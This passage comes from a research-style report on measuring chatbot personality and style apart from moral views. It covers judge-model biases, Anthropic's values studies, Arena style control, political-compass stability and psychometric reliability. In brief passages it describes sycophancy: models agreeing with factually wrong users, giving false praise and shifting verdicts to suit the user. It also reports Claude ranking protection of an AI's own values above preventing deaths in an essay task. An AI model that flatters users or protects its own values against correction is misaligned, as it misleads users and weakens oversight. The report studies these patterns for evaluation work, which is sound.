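| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

OpenAI's models went from using much more bold text than GPT-4o to using much less within one update, and Google's stopped complimenting users on their questions. Scores in the ethics column barely change, but this doesn't show that the models have the same ethics. Most everyday requests don't raise an ethical question, and that low relevance keeps the strength near zero. The trait also records only whether a model brings up ethics, so two models could mention it equally often and take opposite positions.

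Several of the 40 traits are plainly moral. Six are in a group called safety and harm, which includes "suggests illegal activities", and another is agreeing with the user even when the user is factually wrong. A developer can delete these without changing the other scores, which isn't possible in a tournament between traits.

### Checking the judge against people

Language models can recognise personality in writing, as the study from Mainz University also found, but a developer still needs to know how well a particular judge applies a particular rubric. Two members of Findeis's team compared 101 pairs of answers on ten traits without seeing the decisions of the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the people and the judge both marked a trait as relevant, they picked the same answer 88% of the time on average, as often as the two people agreed with each other.

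Agreement varied widely between traits. The judge agreed with the people 95% of the time about which answer was more verbose, 84% about which was more confident and only 64% about which was more factually correct. This low agreement is one good reason to leave factual accuracy out of a style profile; another is that accuracy isn't a matter of style.

People found it harder to decide whether a trait was relevant at all. On politeness, the two researchers agreed about relevance 78% of the time, which sounds respectable, but kappa was only 0.09. The general formula is

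kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Working backwards gives a chance agreement of about 76%. Two people who each call a trait irrelevant for most pairs will agree on most pairs, regardless of what the pairs contain. A developer who reports only percentage agreement could therefore make a vague rubric look sound.

The researchers used the same 101 pairs to choose a judge and to check how good it was, which makes any judge look slightly better than it is. Most of the ten traits concerned length, format or willingness to answer. None was humour, friendliness or enthusiasm, so good agreement on the ten is weak evidence that a judge can recognise those qualities.

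ImpactBench used more people, an outside panel of experts who gave 297 ratings across 18 metrics. The judge matched the panel's majority view in 83.3% of cases, but the experts agreed much less with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 depending on the metric. With this much disagreement, the judge may be matching a narrow majority on a question that has no settled answer, and it would be better to reword the metric than to look for a better judge.

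### How judges go wrong

The halo effect occurs when a rater who likes one quality gives higher marks for others. A judge that disapproves of lying could therefore give different warmth scores to the two warm answers about the dying father. This is probably the most serious error for a style profile, since it mixes morals into a score even when the rubric doesn't mention morals.

In Findeis and colleagues' results, the judge tended to pick the same answer as more factually correct, better structured, more verbose and more confident. The researchers accept that these qualities may really occur together, because a careful answer is often long and well organised, but add that the judge's biases may have exaggerated the link. A developer could test this by rearranging an answer as bullet points, without changing any facts, and checking whether the judge now rates it as more accurate.

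Scoring each trait in a separate request should help, because the judge then has no earlier marks to be consistent with. But scoring forty traits on 500 pairs this way would take 20,000 requests for each model, compared with 500 if the judge scored all the traits together. A compromise is to group the stylistic traits and keep moral traits out of those requests.

Judges also tend to prefer long answers. Findeis and colleagues examined MultiPref, a collection of 10,000 conversations in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo each chose the better of two answers. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the link between being longer and being chosen was 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The model also favoured structured formatting slightly more than either human group did. Longer answers may sometimes be better, so not all of this is error, and GPT-4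 Turbo is an old model. The non-experts preferred longer answers almost as strongly as the model did, so comparing a model's choices with those of ordinary people might not reveal the problem.

Length can mislead a judge even when it uses a rubric to describe answers rather than to choose the better one. A 600-word answer might contain three jokes and a 50-word answer only one, though the shorter answer has more humour per word. The rubric should specify whether to score humour by the number of jokes or by how much of the answer they take up. Developers can also adjust scores for length afterwards.

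A judge may also favour its own style, or that of other models from the same company. Findeis and colleagues used a Gemini judge on Gemini models, so they repeated the work with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. They first measured how much the two judges' scores differed on OpenAI's models, which come from neither judge's company, and then looked for any extra difference on Gemini and Claude models. Switching from the Gemini judge to the Claude judge lowered Gemini models' scores by an average of 0.025 and raised Claude models' by 0.016.

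Those averages are small because the effects on different traits partly cancelled out. The typical shift on a single trait was about 0.11 for Gemini models and 0.07 for Claude models. The largest was 0.54, on the trait of giving conclusions without full reasoning. The researchers can't tell whether the judges preferred their own families or interpreted some traits differently.

A judge's interpretation of a trait probably affects its scores. The Gemini judge rated GPT-5.1-Chat about as casual as GPT-4o, with a strength of 0.03, while the Claude judge gave it 0.63. Neither judge is related to that model, so they most likely interpreted "casual" differently. A rubric that listed contractions, slang and sentence fragments might have brought their scores closer together.

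The two judges even disagreed about Claude 3.7 Sonnet's use of bold and italics, which one scored at −0.42 and the other at −0.18. A program could measure this by counting asterisks, and developers should use one instead of a judge for any feature that can be counted.

The judges mostly agreed on the order of the ten models. The median correlation between their rankings was 0.83 across traits, compared with about 0.93 when the researchers resampled a single judge's decisions. A second judge from a different company is therefore a fairly easy safeguard to add. If two judges disagree about which model is more casual, the profile should report both scores or neither.

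### Values in real conversations

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has used judge models on people's real conversations instead of test requests. Its two studies measure what it calls "values", which include both style and morals.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) started with 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer depended more on interpretation than on fact. A Claude model then named the values each answer expressed, counting as a value any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to have guided the answer. For instance, if a user complains that their job doesn't match their role, suggesting that they reshape the role expresses "personal agency", while suggesting that they use the job to learn new skills expresses "professional growth".

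The result was a list of 3,307 values. The five most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Professionalism, clarity and thoroughness could all describe how someone writes. Some less common values, such as "child safety", are clearly moral.

Human reviewers found that the labels accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because "helpfulness" is an accurate label for almost any useful answer. The result doesn't show that another judge would have named the same values if it were free to choose any words.

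The second study, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, came out in July 2026. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339 by hand. They then sampled 309,815 conversations about subjective tasks, split evenly across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the conversations came from a two-week period in May 2026. Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation.

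When models are compared on real conversations rather than a fixed set of requests, differences in what users ask can look like differences between the models. If people ask Sonnet about heartbreak and Opus about contracts, Sonnet will look warmer even if both models would have answered every message identically. Anthropic therefore controlled for each conversation's task, topic and the values the user expressed, to compare answers to similar requests. These controls may still miss some differences, such as how upset the user is.

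The researchers then looked for values that tended to appear together, much as factor analysis does with ratings of people, and found four main axes. Each axis runs between two groups of values. These are the values that contributed most to each end:

| Axis | First end | Second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | Accommodation, adaptability, respect for preferences, engagement | Responsible communication, responsibility, responsible guidance, harm reduction |
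| Warmth vs. rigour | Positive framing, warmth, positivity, encouragement | Rigour, accuracy, transparency, efficiency |
| Depth vs. brevity | Nuance, depth and substance, user empowerment, critical thinking | Brevity, respect for preferences, compliance, accommodation |
| Candour vs. execution | Intellectual honesty, honesty, intellectual humility, transparency | Results orientation, optimisation, action orientation, order |

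Together the four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values. If all 339 values varied equally and were uncorrelated, any four axes would capture only about 1.2% (4/339), so the patterns are real. But the other 85% of the variation lies outside these axes, so two models with the same position on all four could still differ in many ways.

### Manner and ethics on the same axis

The axis from deference to caution mixes style with moral position more than the others do. Its cautious end combines adding caveats with harm reduction, which can involve a moral judgement about what to help with. At the deferential end, "accommodation" has the same double meaning as "agreeable". If a new model moves towards caution, the axis alone doesn't show whether it mentions risks more often or has become stricter about what it will help with.

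The axis from warmth to rigour has a different fault, because a model can move towards the warm end either by adding encouragement or by being less accurate and less transparent. Of the four answers about the dying father, the warm one that forbids the lie expresses both affection and a concern for truth, so it might land near the middle, where a curt answer that shows neither could also land. Anthropic notes that Claude can express warmth and rigour in the same conversation, and that the axis opposes them only because they tend not to appear together. To measure warmth by itself, a developer would have to count the warm values and ignore the rigorous ones.

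The candour-against-execution axis sets honesty, a moral trait, against qualities such as order and optimisation. Someone who glanced at the chart might think a model that scores high on execution is dishonest, but that isn't necessarily true. The depth-against-brevity axis comes closest to measuring only style, although its brevity end includes compliance.

Some values also count towards more than one axis. Transparency counts towards both rigour and candour, and accommodation towards both deference and brevity. A model that became more transparent would shift on two axes, which a reader could easily mistake for two separate changes.

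Anthropic's researchers wanted to summarise everything Claude's answers expressed, so none of this is a mistake. Someone who wanted a style profile could have a panel pick out the stylistic values from the 339, then look for axes among those alone. Those axes might be quite different, just as Saucier's factors changed when he added evaluative words to his list.

### Differences between Claude models and languages

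Anthropic reports each model's average position in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations. A standard deviation measures how widely the individual conversations are spread.

| Model | Reported positions |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 towards warmth, 0.14 towards deference, 0.14 towards brevity |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.10 towards rigour, 0.09 towards deference, 0.08 towards brevity |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.24 towards caution, 0.23 towards depth |

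These differences are small. Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.27 standard deviations higher than Opus 4.6 on warmth. If each model's scores follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, a randomly chosen Sonnet conversation would be warmer than a randomly chosen Opus one about 58% of the time, so a user who had a single chat with each could easily misjudge which model was warmer. The differences are still very unlikely to be due to chance, because each average covers about 100,000 conversations.

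The positions fit the models' reputations, though not perfectly. Users had complained that Opus 4.7 hedged more than other models, and Anthropic had described Sonnet 4.6 as warm when it launched. The accompanying text describes Opus 4.7 as leaning most towards rigour, but the three models' positions should average roughly zero, which would put Opus 4.7 at only about 0.07, behind Opus 4.6.

Short descriptions of what Claude did in each conversation are more informative than the positions. Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to affirm users' ideas, joke and match their tone. Opus 4.7 was more likely to challenge false assumptions, criticise users' work and suggest next steps. A developer could turn most of these descriptions into descriptive rubric items. "Affirms the user's ideas" would need to be split, because it covers both a friendly habit and false praise.

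Claude's style varied most between languages on two axes, warmth to rigour and candour to execution. It was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more polite, more playful and readier to praise people's work. It leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it more often corrected details and asked for evidence. It was most candid in Dutch and leaned most towards execution in Indonesian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

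The judge may account for some of this. Claude labelled the conversations in all 20 languages, and it might count ordinary courtesy as warmth in Hindi but not in Russian. Native speakers could check this by labelling a few hundred conversations in each language with the same list of values.

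## Holding the moral content constant

A warmth score can be misleading even when the judge model follows a good rubric. People are usually friendlier when they agree with someone than when they have to say the person is wrong, and the same may be true of chat models. If so, a model's average warmth depends partly on how often it agrees with its users, and therefore on its moral views. A better rubric won't fix this, because the judge is scoring the replies correctly, so the developer has to compare different replies or adjust the scores afterwards.

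### How agreement can look like warmth

Suppose users put moral claims to two models, such as "It's fine to lie to my dying father." In this invented example, both models average 70 out of 100 for warmth when they agree with the user and 40 when they disagree. Model A agrees with 80% of the claims and Model B with 20%. Their average scores are:

Model A: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64

Model B: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40 = 46

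The two models sound as warm as each other both when they agree and when they disagree, so the whole 18-point gap comes from how often they agree. To remove the gap, the developer can calculate what each model would score if it agreed half the time, which is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55 for both.

As the raw scores indicate, a company whose users make similar claims would get warmer replies on average from Model A. But Model B might be warmer with users who hold the opposite opinions, so the raw scores describe neither model's manner well.

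Equal weighting works here because disagreement lowers both models' warmth by the same amount. Suppose instead that Model C scores 80 when it agrees and 30 when it disagrees, while Model D scores 60 and 50. Both average 55 when agreeing and disagreeing replies are weighted equally. If both models agreed 80% of the time, C would average 70 and D 58, but if both agreed 20% of the time, C would average 40 and D 52. No single number describes these two models well, so the profile should give the warmth of agreeing and disagreeing replies separately.

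### Choosing and matching the requests

The simplest way to keep moral verdicts out of a style score is to ask only morally neutral questions, such as how to fix a dishwasher. A panel should check the questions, because some only seem neutral. For example, a request to plan a cheap weekend in Rome may prompt one model to comment on the emissions from flying.

The drawback is that the profile covers only everyday requests. A model may be cheerful when answering a question about dishwashers but stern with someone who confesses to an affair. Lu and colleagues found that models tended to drift from their default personas when users made emotional disclosures, so a profile built from household questions may not apply to those conversations.

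A developer who matches prompts by topic can include serious subjects. For example, one user might ask how to arrange hospital visits to a dying father, and another might ask whether to lie to a dying father. If a model is much less warm towards the second user, the moral question might explain the difference, but the sadness of the topic doesn't, because both situations are sad. However, matched prompts take more work to write, and the match is never perfect. In this example, the question about lying is also more intimate than the one about visits.

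Pairing prompts that make opposite moral claims is often better. One user says lying to the father would be fine, another says it would be wrong, and the rest of the message is identical. A model with a settled view will agree with exactly one of them, so its agreement rate is 50% whatever its view is. The developer gets the equally weighted score without any calculation.

These mirrored prompts also reveal models that change their verdict to suit the user. If Model A still agreed 80% of the time, it would have to agree with both users in at least 60% of the pairs. The developer should report these double agreements separately, since they aren't a matter of style. However, mirroring doubles the number of prompts, and some claims have no believable opposite, since few users would write, for example, that it's fine to beat a dog.

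### Rewriting answers to test the scorer

To check whether a scorer confuses style with morals, the developer can write the answers instead of collecting them from a model. One test keeps the moral verdict fixed and varies the style. For example, the developer writes warm, blunt, formal and joking versions of an answer that forbids a particular lie. The scorer should give all four the same moral score. If it rates the blunt version as stricter, tone is affecting the score.

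The reverse test keeps the style the same and changes the verdict, as in the two warm answers about the dying father. Any gap between their warmth scores comes from the scorer.

It is hard to change an answer's style without changing something else. The warm answer against the lie includes "I don't think you should, though", whereas the blunt one is "No." The warm version is less firm, so a scorer has some reason to rate it as more lenient. The reasons given can also differ in warmth. "It will comfort him" is kinder than "he is trusting you to tell him the truth", even in the same tone. Someone other than the writer should therefore check that the versions differ only in what the test is meant to change. Even then, the results describe only the scorer, since no model produced the answers in ordinary use.

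### Crossing style and verdict

A full crossing combines every style with every verdict, as the table of four answers did. Suppose a judge gives these average warmth scores to many such answers:

| | Lie is permissible | Lie is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 82 | 70 |
| Blunt | 30 | 26 |

The warm answers average 76 and the blunt ones 28, a 48-point difference that reflects style, as intended. The answers that permit the lie average 56 and those that forbid it 48, although the verdict shouldn't affect the score. This 8-point bias is uneven. It is 12 points for warm answers and 4 for blunt ones, so a developer who tested only blunt answers would have thought the judge was nearly unbiased.

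A developer can also give every model the same set of verdicts to defend and let it choose how to defend them. This prevents differences in how often the models choose each verdict from affecting the comparison. However, a model may refuse, or may write like an advocate for an assigned position rather than in its default persona.

Testing every combination quickly requires many answers. Five styles, two verdicts, three lengths and 30 dilemmas already require 900. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gave models the Political Compass, a questionnaire about economic and social views, and varied eight features of the prompt, including its language, wording and order of options. For a model playing a political character, this allowed 134,400 combinations, each with 62 questions.

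They instead tested 300 combinations chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which makes every setting of every feature appear about equally often. Each of the 14 languages, for instance, appeared about 21 times. The sample gives a good estimate of how much each feature matters on average, but not of how every pair of features works together. A developer could therefore test every combination of style and verdict, since the test is meant to measure how those two interact, and sample the other features.

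### Adjusting the scores by regression

Sometimes a developer has only conversations that have already taken place, and can't choose the prompts. Regression can then do the same job as reweighting. For Models A and B, the equation is

warmth = a + b × (model is A) + c × (reply agrees)

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it isn't. In the example, the fitted values are a = 40, b = 0 and c = 30, so a disagreeing reply scores 40, agreement adds 30 points, and which model wrote the reply makes no difference.

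If the developer leaves agreement out of the equation, a becomes 46 and b becomes 18, so Model A seems 18 points warmer. This false gap is the effect of agreement multiplied by the difference in agreement rates, 30 × (0.8 − 0.2). By the same formula, two models that agreed with users 55% and 50% of the time would have a false gap of only 1.5 points.

When models react differently to disagreement, as C and D do, the equation needs another term that multiplies the model by agreement. Regression can also account for several things at once, and Anthropic used it this way when it compared Claude models on real conversations. But the models' positions need to overlap somewhat. If one model agrees with every claim about eating meat and another with none, there is no data on how warm the first is when it disagrees or the second when it agrees, so the adjusted score is a guess.

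### When an adjustment removes a real difference

Regression can also remove part of the style that the developer wants to measure. Suppose Model E opens its replies with two sentences of sympathy and Model F doesn't. E averages 120 words and a warmth score of 62, and F averages 80 words and a score of 50. If each extra word is associated with 0.3 points of warmth, adjusting for length removes 40 × 0.3 = 12 points, which is the whole gap. But the 40 extra words are the sympathy that makes E warmer, so the adjustment hides a real difference in style.

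Statisticians call length a mediator here, because the warm style produces the extra length and the extra length raises the score. Agreement might be a mediator too. If a friendly manner makes a model more likely to give way, some of Model A's extra agreement comes from its warmth, and scoring both models at 55 hides a real difference. The scores alone can't show whether this happens, so the developer would have to change a model's manner and see whether its verdicts also change.

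It is fairly safe to adjust for anything fixed before the model replied, such as the topic, the language or the user's claim. For features of the reply itself, including length and agreement, the profile should show both raw and adjusted scores.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The best-known adjustment of this kind works in the opposite direction, removing style in order to see quality. By 2024 the organisers of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by its users' votes, suspected that long, heavily formatted answers were winning votes that their content hadn't earned. In August of that year, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley-Terry model behind the ranking: length, headers, bold text and lists. With length alone, the equation is

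log-odds that the left answer wins = (strength of left model − strength of right model) + g × (length difference)

Here g measures how much voters favour longer answers. The length difference is the gap between the two answers' lengths, divided by their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

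After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect. Li and colleagues accept that the adjustment may remove some real quality, because a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better. They hoped to separate the two with randomised trials.

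The method is still in use, with additions. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a version that also accounts for emoji and for how positive an answer sounds, though LMArena (now called Arena) cautions that positive answers may also tend to be better. In May 2026 Arena added two corrections unrelated to style, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). One adjusts for voters who favour the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage that models had when an earlier reply in the same chat came from their own company.

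Style control hasn't worked everywhere. In August 2025 Arena returned its web search leaderboard to the ordinary ranking after noticing that style affected votes differently there, and as of late October 2026 it hadn't announced a reversal. A developer who adjusts for length should likewise estimate its effect separately for each kind of request, since tutoring and customer service may need different corrections.

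### Separating what is said from how it is said

Political scientists and computer scientists have also tried to separate political positions from how they are presented. In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 11 open models to write ten news headlines on each of 14 divisive topics, such as immigration and gun control. Because every model got the same requests, differences between their headlines came from the models.

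To find a model's stance, they also had it write headlines for and against each issue, including ten labeled "Pro same-sex marriage". They then measured how similar in meaning each ordinary headline was to the nearest headline on each side. The model's score was the difference between the two average similarities. For example, averages of 0.80 for the supporting headlines and 0.57 for the opposing ones would give a score of 23% in support, which is what Llama 2 13B scored on same-sex marriage. On the death penalty, it scored only 3.2% in opposition.

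They analysed presentation separately from stance. For content, they looked at which aspects of a topic and which people or groups the headlines mentioned. For style, they looked for slanted writing and for positive or negative language about those people and groups. Models that took the same side still chose different details and presented them differently, so a model's stance wasn't enough to predict its presentation.

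For a personality profile, the main weakness is that this measure of style includes some moral content. A headline that calls a politician "disgraced", for example, expresses a judgement of that politician. The stance scores are also flawed because each model wrote its own supporting and opposing headlines, so models that wrote weak ones were measured against a different standard from the others.

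Bang and colleagues also treated a model that leans neither way as the ideal. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that political neutrality has no clear definition, so bias away from it has none either. This problem matters less for a style profile, which only has to show whether two models' positions differ.

Later papers still cite the 2024 paper, including *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), but not all of them keep the separation. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) combines the results of four methods into one index. One method compares models' wording with that of Republican and Democratic legislators, and another uses political orientation tests. Such an index may give a steadier estimate of a model's overall lean, but a developer who wants to know whether the lean is in the wording or in the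 positions needs the four results separately.

### Measuring the moral side

To show that a style score and a moral score measure different things, the developer needs both scores. A judge model's general preference between answers can't serve as the moral score, because *Style Outweighs Substance* found that such preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

Coppolillo and Ferrara (2026), in *MOSAIC*, offer a ready-made collection of tests. It has 242 items from nine questionnaires and 400 scenarios from four online games about moral dilemmas. The games have the advantage that the model only picks an option, so its tone can't influence the result:

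- The Moral Machine asks whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash.
- My Goodness asks who should receive a $100 donation.
- Last Haven sets the habitats of endangered species against human benefits such as a hospital.
- Tinker Tots asks which embryo to choose in fertility treatment.

A developer shouldn't use the whole collection as a moral score, because sixty of the questionnaire items come from the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into personality types such as introverted or extraverted. The scale for sympathy towards unfortunate people is mixed in much the same way as warmth. The moral foundations questionnaire, which covers concerns such as care, loyalty and authority, is a better choice, as are the scales about equality and merit.

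Coppolillo and Ferrara ran each test five times on Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B. Each model answered the same questionnaire very consistently, but its results on different tests often conflicted. Gemini favoured saving more lives in the car crashes but showed no significant preference for doing so with donations. Qwen treated men and women alike in the crashes, but preferred to donate to women and preferred male embryos.

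Models that scored higher on caring also scored higher on support for some groups dominating others, the reverse of the pattern in people. With only three models, one unusual model can reverse a correlation, and a tendency to agree with statements might also contribute. The conflicts between games are harder to dismiss because they occur within a single model. It therefore seems wise to use several moral tests and report each result separately, since a warmth score that is unrelated to one test may still be related to another.

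### How stable Political Compass scores are

Many researchers measure political views with the Political Compass. It scores agreement with 62 statements on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. Debevc and colleagues gave it to eight open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Changing the language often moved a score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, and rewording the instructions also affected scores.

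Assigning the model a character produced much larger shifts. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis by default, 6.94 when told to support free markets and −7.42 when told to be a Marxist. The test can therefore detect large political differences, but a half-point gap between two models could easily come from how the researchers asked the questions.

A score near the centre is especially easy to misread. A model that always picks the first option in the usual order scores 4.36 on the social axis, which looks distinctly authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues cancelled out this effect by also reversing the options and their labels, but as a result a model that ignores the statements scores at the centre. Gemma 3 1B scored close to the centre, and exactly half of its answers leaned towards the libertarian left, as they would by chance. By comparison, 71% of the largest Gemma model's answers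 on the economic axis leaned left.

When the researchers told that larger model to be a centrist, its share of "strongly" answers to economic statements fell from 61% to 21%, but its share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%. The model mostly kept its positions and expressed them more mildly. A developer who looked only at the overall score would see a move towards the centre and might conclude that the model's politics had changed.

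Multiple-choice answers and conversation can also give different results. In one comparison, models that reasoned and wrote a reply before choosing an option scored 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian than models that chose immediately. Only 12 prompts per model matched across the two methods, so those figures are rough. Still, comparing one model's multiple-choice score with another's chat score would be unwise.

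### Length and context change the values a model expresses

Two models may seem to differ in values because one writes more, even when the moral questions are matched. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested the effect of response length on the values expressed by models with under 10 billion parameters. In one version, a model chose between two actions in an everyday dilemma, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. In the other, it gave 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on its highest-priority values.

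The values inferred from the short answers were only weakly related to those inferred from the long ones. Rankings based on five arguments also differed from those based on 10 or 20, though the latter two agreed better with each other. Some of the mismatch may come from the method, since choosing an action and ranking arguments are different tasks. Larger models may be more consistent. But a developer who compares a terse model with a talkative one should ask both for answers of the same length, and preferably try more than one length.

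Nair and Wang also found that models tended to give more specific arguments for values they ranked lower. In some cases, the model added counterarguments in favour of values it preferred. A model's score for "gives detailed arguments" could therefore change with the side it is defending, even though the trait looks purely stylistic.

The task matters as well. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models made each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. Some choices were about which of two countries was more democratic or had "better vibes". Others were between outcomes, such as receiving $1 million or preventing a death in a particular region.

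For the country questions, the researchers compared every pair of tasks for each model and question, and found a significant difference in 37% of cases. For one model, they also tried rewording the question, which made a significant difference in 10% of cases, and changing how randomly the model picked its words, which made a significant difference in 5%. At their threshold, about 5% of comparisons would appear significant by chance.

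The models' broad priorities were much more stable. Rankings of the 50 outcomes under different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the amount of money that a model treated as equal to a human life typically varied by a factor of 1.89. With no task, Claude ranked preventing one death in any of seven world regions above preventing changes to an AI's own values. When it was writing a school essay, it reversed that order for six of the seven regions.

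A model writing a Reddit post may make the choice it predicts a Reddit user would make, so these shifts may not be changes in its values. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate this explanation from a change in values. Either way, a developer who measures warmth in tutoring sessions and morals in bare multiple-choice questions can't tell whether a mismatch comes from the traits or the tasks.

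Leaving out the task doesn't solve the problem, because a "neutral" prompt can itself make a model look formal and cautious. Without a task, the models reasoned in a formal, essay-like manner and hedged more than under any of the four tasks. In a smaller experiment, nine models wrote about 100 topics for the same five contexts, and the researchers scored the texts for emotions and the Big Five. For every trait, the models' ranking differed across contexts, but their scores were so close that tiny shifts could reorder them. A developer should therefore check how far apart the scores are before treating a change of rank as a change of manner.

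## Checking that the profile is reliable and valid

Suppose a model's profile gives it 62 out of 100 for warmth. If the test is reliable, anyone who repeats it will get about 62 again. If it is valid, the score reflects warmth and not, say, the length of the model's answers. Psychologists call the quality a test is meant to measure, in this case warmth, the test's construct.

It makes sense to check reliability first. *Personality testing of large language models* (2024) argues that a personality trait is stable over time by definition. If a model's scores change from one occasion to the next, there is no good reason to expect them to predict its behavior.

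### Repeat runs and reworded prompts

The simplest check is to run the procedure again with the same prompts and settings, preferably some weeks later, because companies sometimes update a model without renaming it. If the answers vary only because the model's output is partly random, averaging more runs will give a more precise result. The uncertainty in an average is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points, nine runs leave an uncertainty of 0.2 and 36 runs leave 0.1.

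Juan Manuel Contreras did this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asking each model the same 300 questions 30 times. The models' scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or more with their scores from the last 15.

Repeating the same wording can't show how much the wording matters, though. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested this with the PERSIST system in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, a 2026 conference paper. They gave more than twenty open-weight models the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a 27-item Dark Triad test, and collected over two million answers. They put the questions in 250 random orders and reworded each one 100 times. In most tests, they also had the models always choose the most likely word, to limit the effect of chance. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters,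 answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

That figure is for single questions, and a trait score averages several. If the errors are independent, the average of nine questions varies by only 0.3/√9, or 0.1 points. But averaging doesn't help if a change of order shifts all nine answers the same way. Reordering made a difference only when the model could see its earlier answers, so asking each question in a new conversation avoids the problem. Variation from wording is harder to avoid, and in the four largest models it was greater than variation from order, so it is better to write several versions of each question and average the results.

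Other remedies that Tosato and colleagues tried did not help. They replaced items about human life with items suited to a chatbot, so that "Tends to find fault with others" became "Leans towards a critical tone", but the answers varied just as much. Letting models reason before answering generally made their answers vary more. Larger models gave steadier answers, but their scores were also more extreme, and scores near the end of a scale have less room to vary.

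People are somewhat inconsistent too, so a human comparison is useful. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 models with 150 Americans on established questionnaires about sexism, racism and moral foundations, along with reworded versions. When the questions were reworded, most models kept their answers as often as the people did. Reversing the order of the answer options should make almost no difference, but it changed the models' answers far more than rewording did. On the sexism test, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer only 19% of the time, about what random picking would produce.

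For a profile based on scored replies, the developer can split the requests at random into two halves, score each model on both, and correlate the two sets of scores. If the halves correlate at r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the full set:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

Halves that correlate at 0.60 give a reliability of 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. A more general version shows what would happen with k times as much data:

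new reliability = k × old / (1 + (k − 1) × old)

In Contreras's study, people rated the models' replies on five traits, and a typical model received 37 ratings per trait. The reliability of the models' average ratings ranged from 0.31 for verbosity to 0.62 for guardedness. Raising the reliability for verbosity to 0.80 would take about 8.9 times as many ratings, or around 330 per model. Few studies collect that many, which is one reason many correlations in this field are hard to interpret.

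### What counts as the sample

A developer can do the checks above, or a version of them, with a single model. The remaining checks depend mostly on correlations across a sample. In psychology the sample is a group of people, but it is less obvious what the sample should be for language models.

Thirty runs of one model are more like one person taking the test thirty times than like thirty people. Contreras therefore gave each of a model's 15 runs a weight of 1/15 in the main analysis, so that every model counted once. Serapio-García's group instead assigned a model many characters and treated each character as a person, but this mainly tests how well the model can play a role. For a profile of default personas, it is probably best to count each model as one person, as Meyer and colleagues do.

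This makes for small samples. If two scores correlate at 0.40, the range of true correlations that would fit the data reasonably well (the 95% confidence interval) depends heavily on the number of models:

| Models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.31 to 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.01 to 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.14 to 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.55 |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume that the models are unrelated. Three sizes of Claude share a developer, much of their training data and probably most of their manner, so adding the second and third tells us less than adding three models from three companies. A rough formula for the equivalent number of unrelated models is

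n / (1 + (m − 1) × a × b)

where n is the number of models, m is the number per family, and a and b are the correlations between members of a family on each of the two scores. If a and b are both 0.7, then 24 models in eight families of three are worth about 24/1.98, or 12.

Contreras's 25 models came from 17 developers, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek made 12 of them. Recalculating a result with each developer left out in turn can show how much it depends on one family of models. A company with only six versions of its own model can't learn much from correlations across them, but it can still report how steady each version's scores are and how much they changed from one version to the next.

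### Internal consistency and factor structure

Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, depends on the number of items, k, and their average correlation, r. When the items vary equally, it is

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

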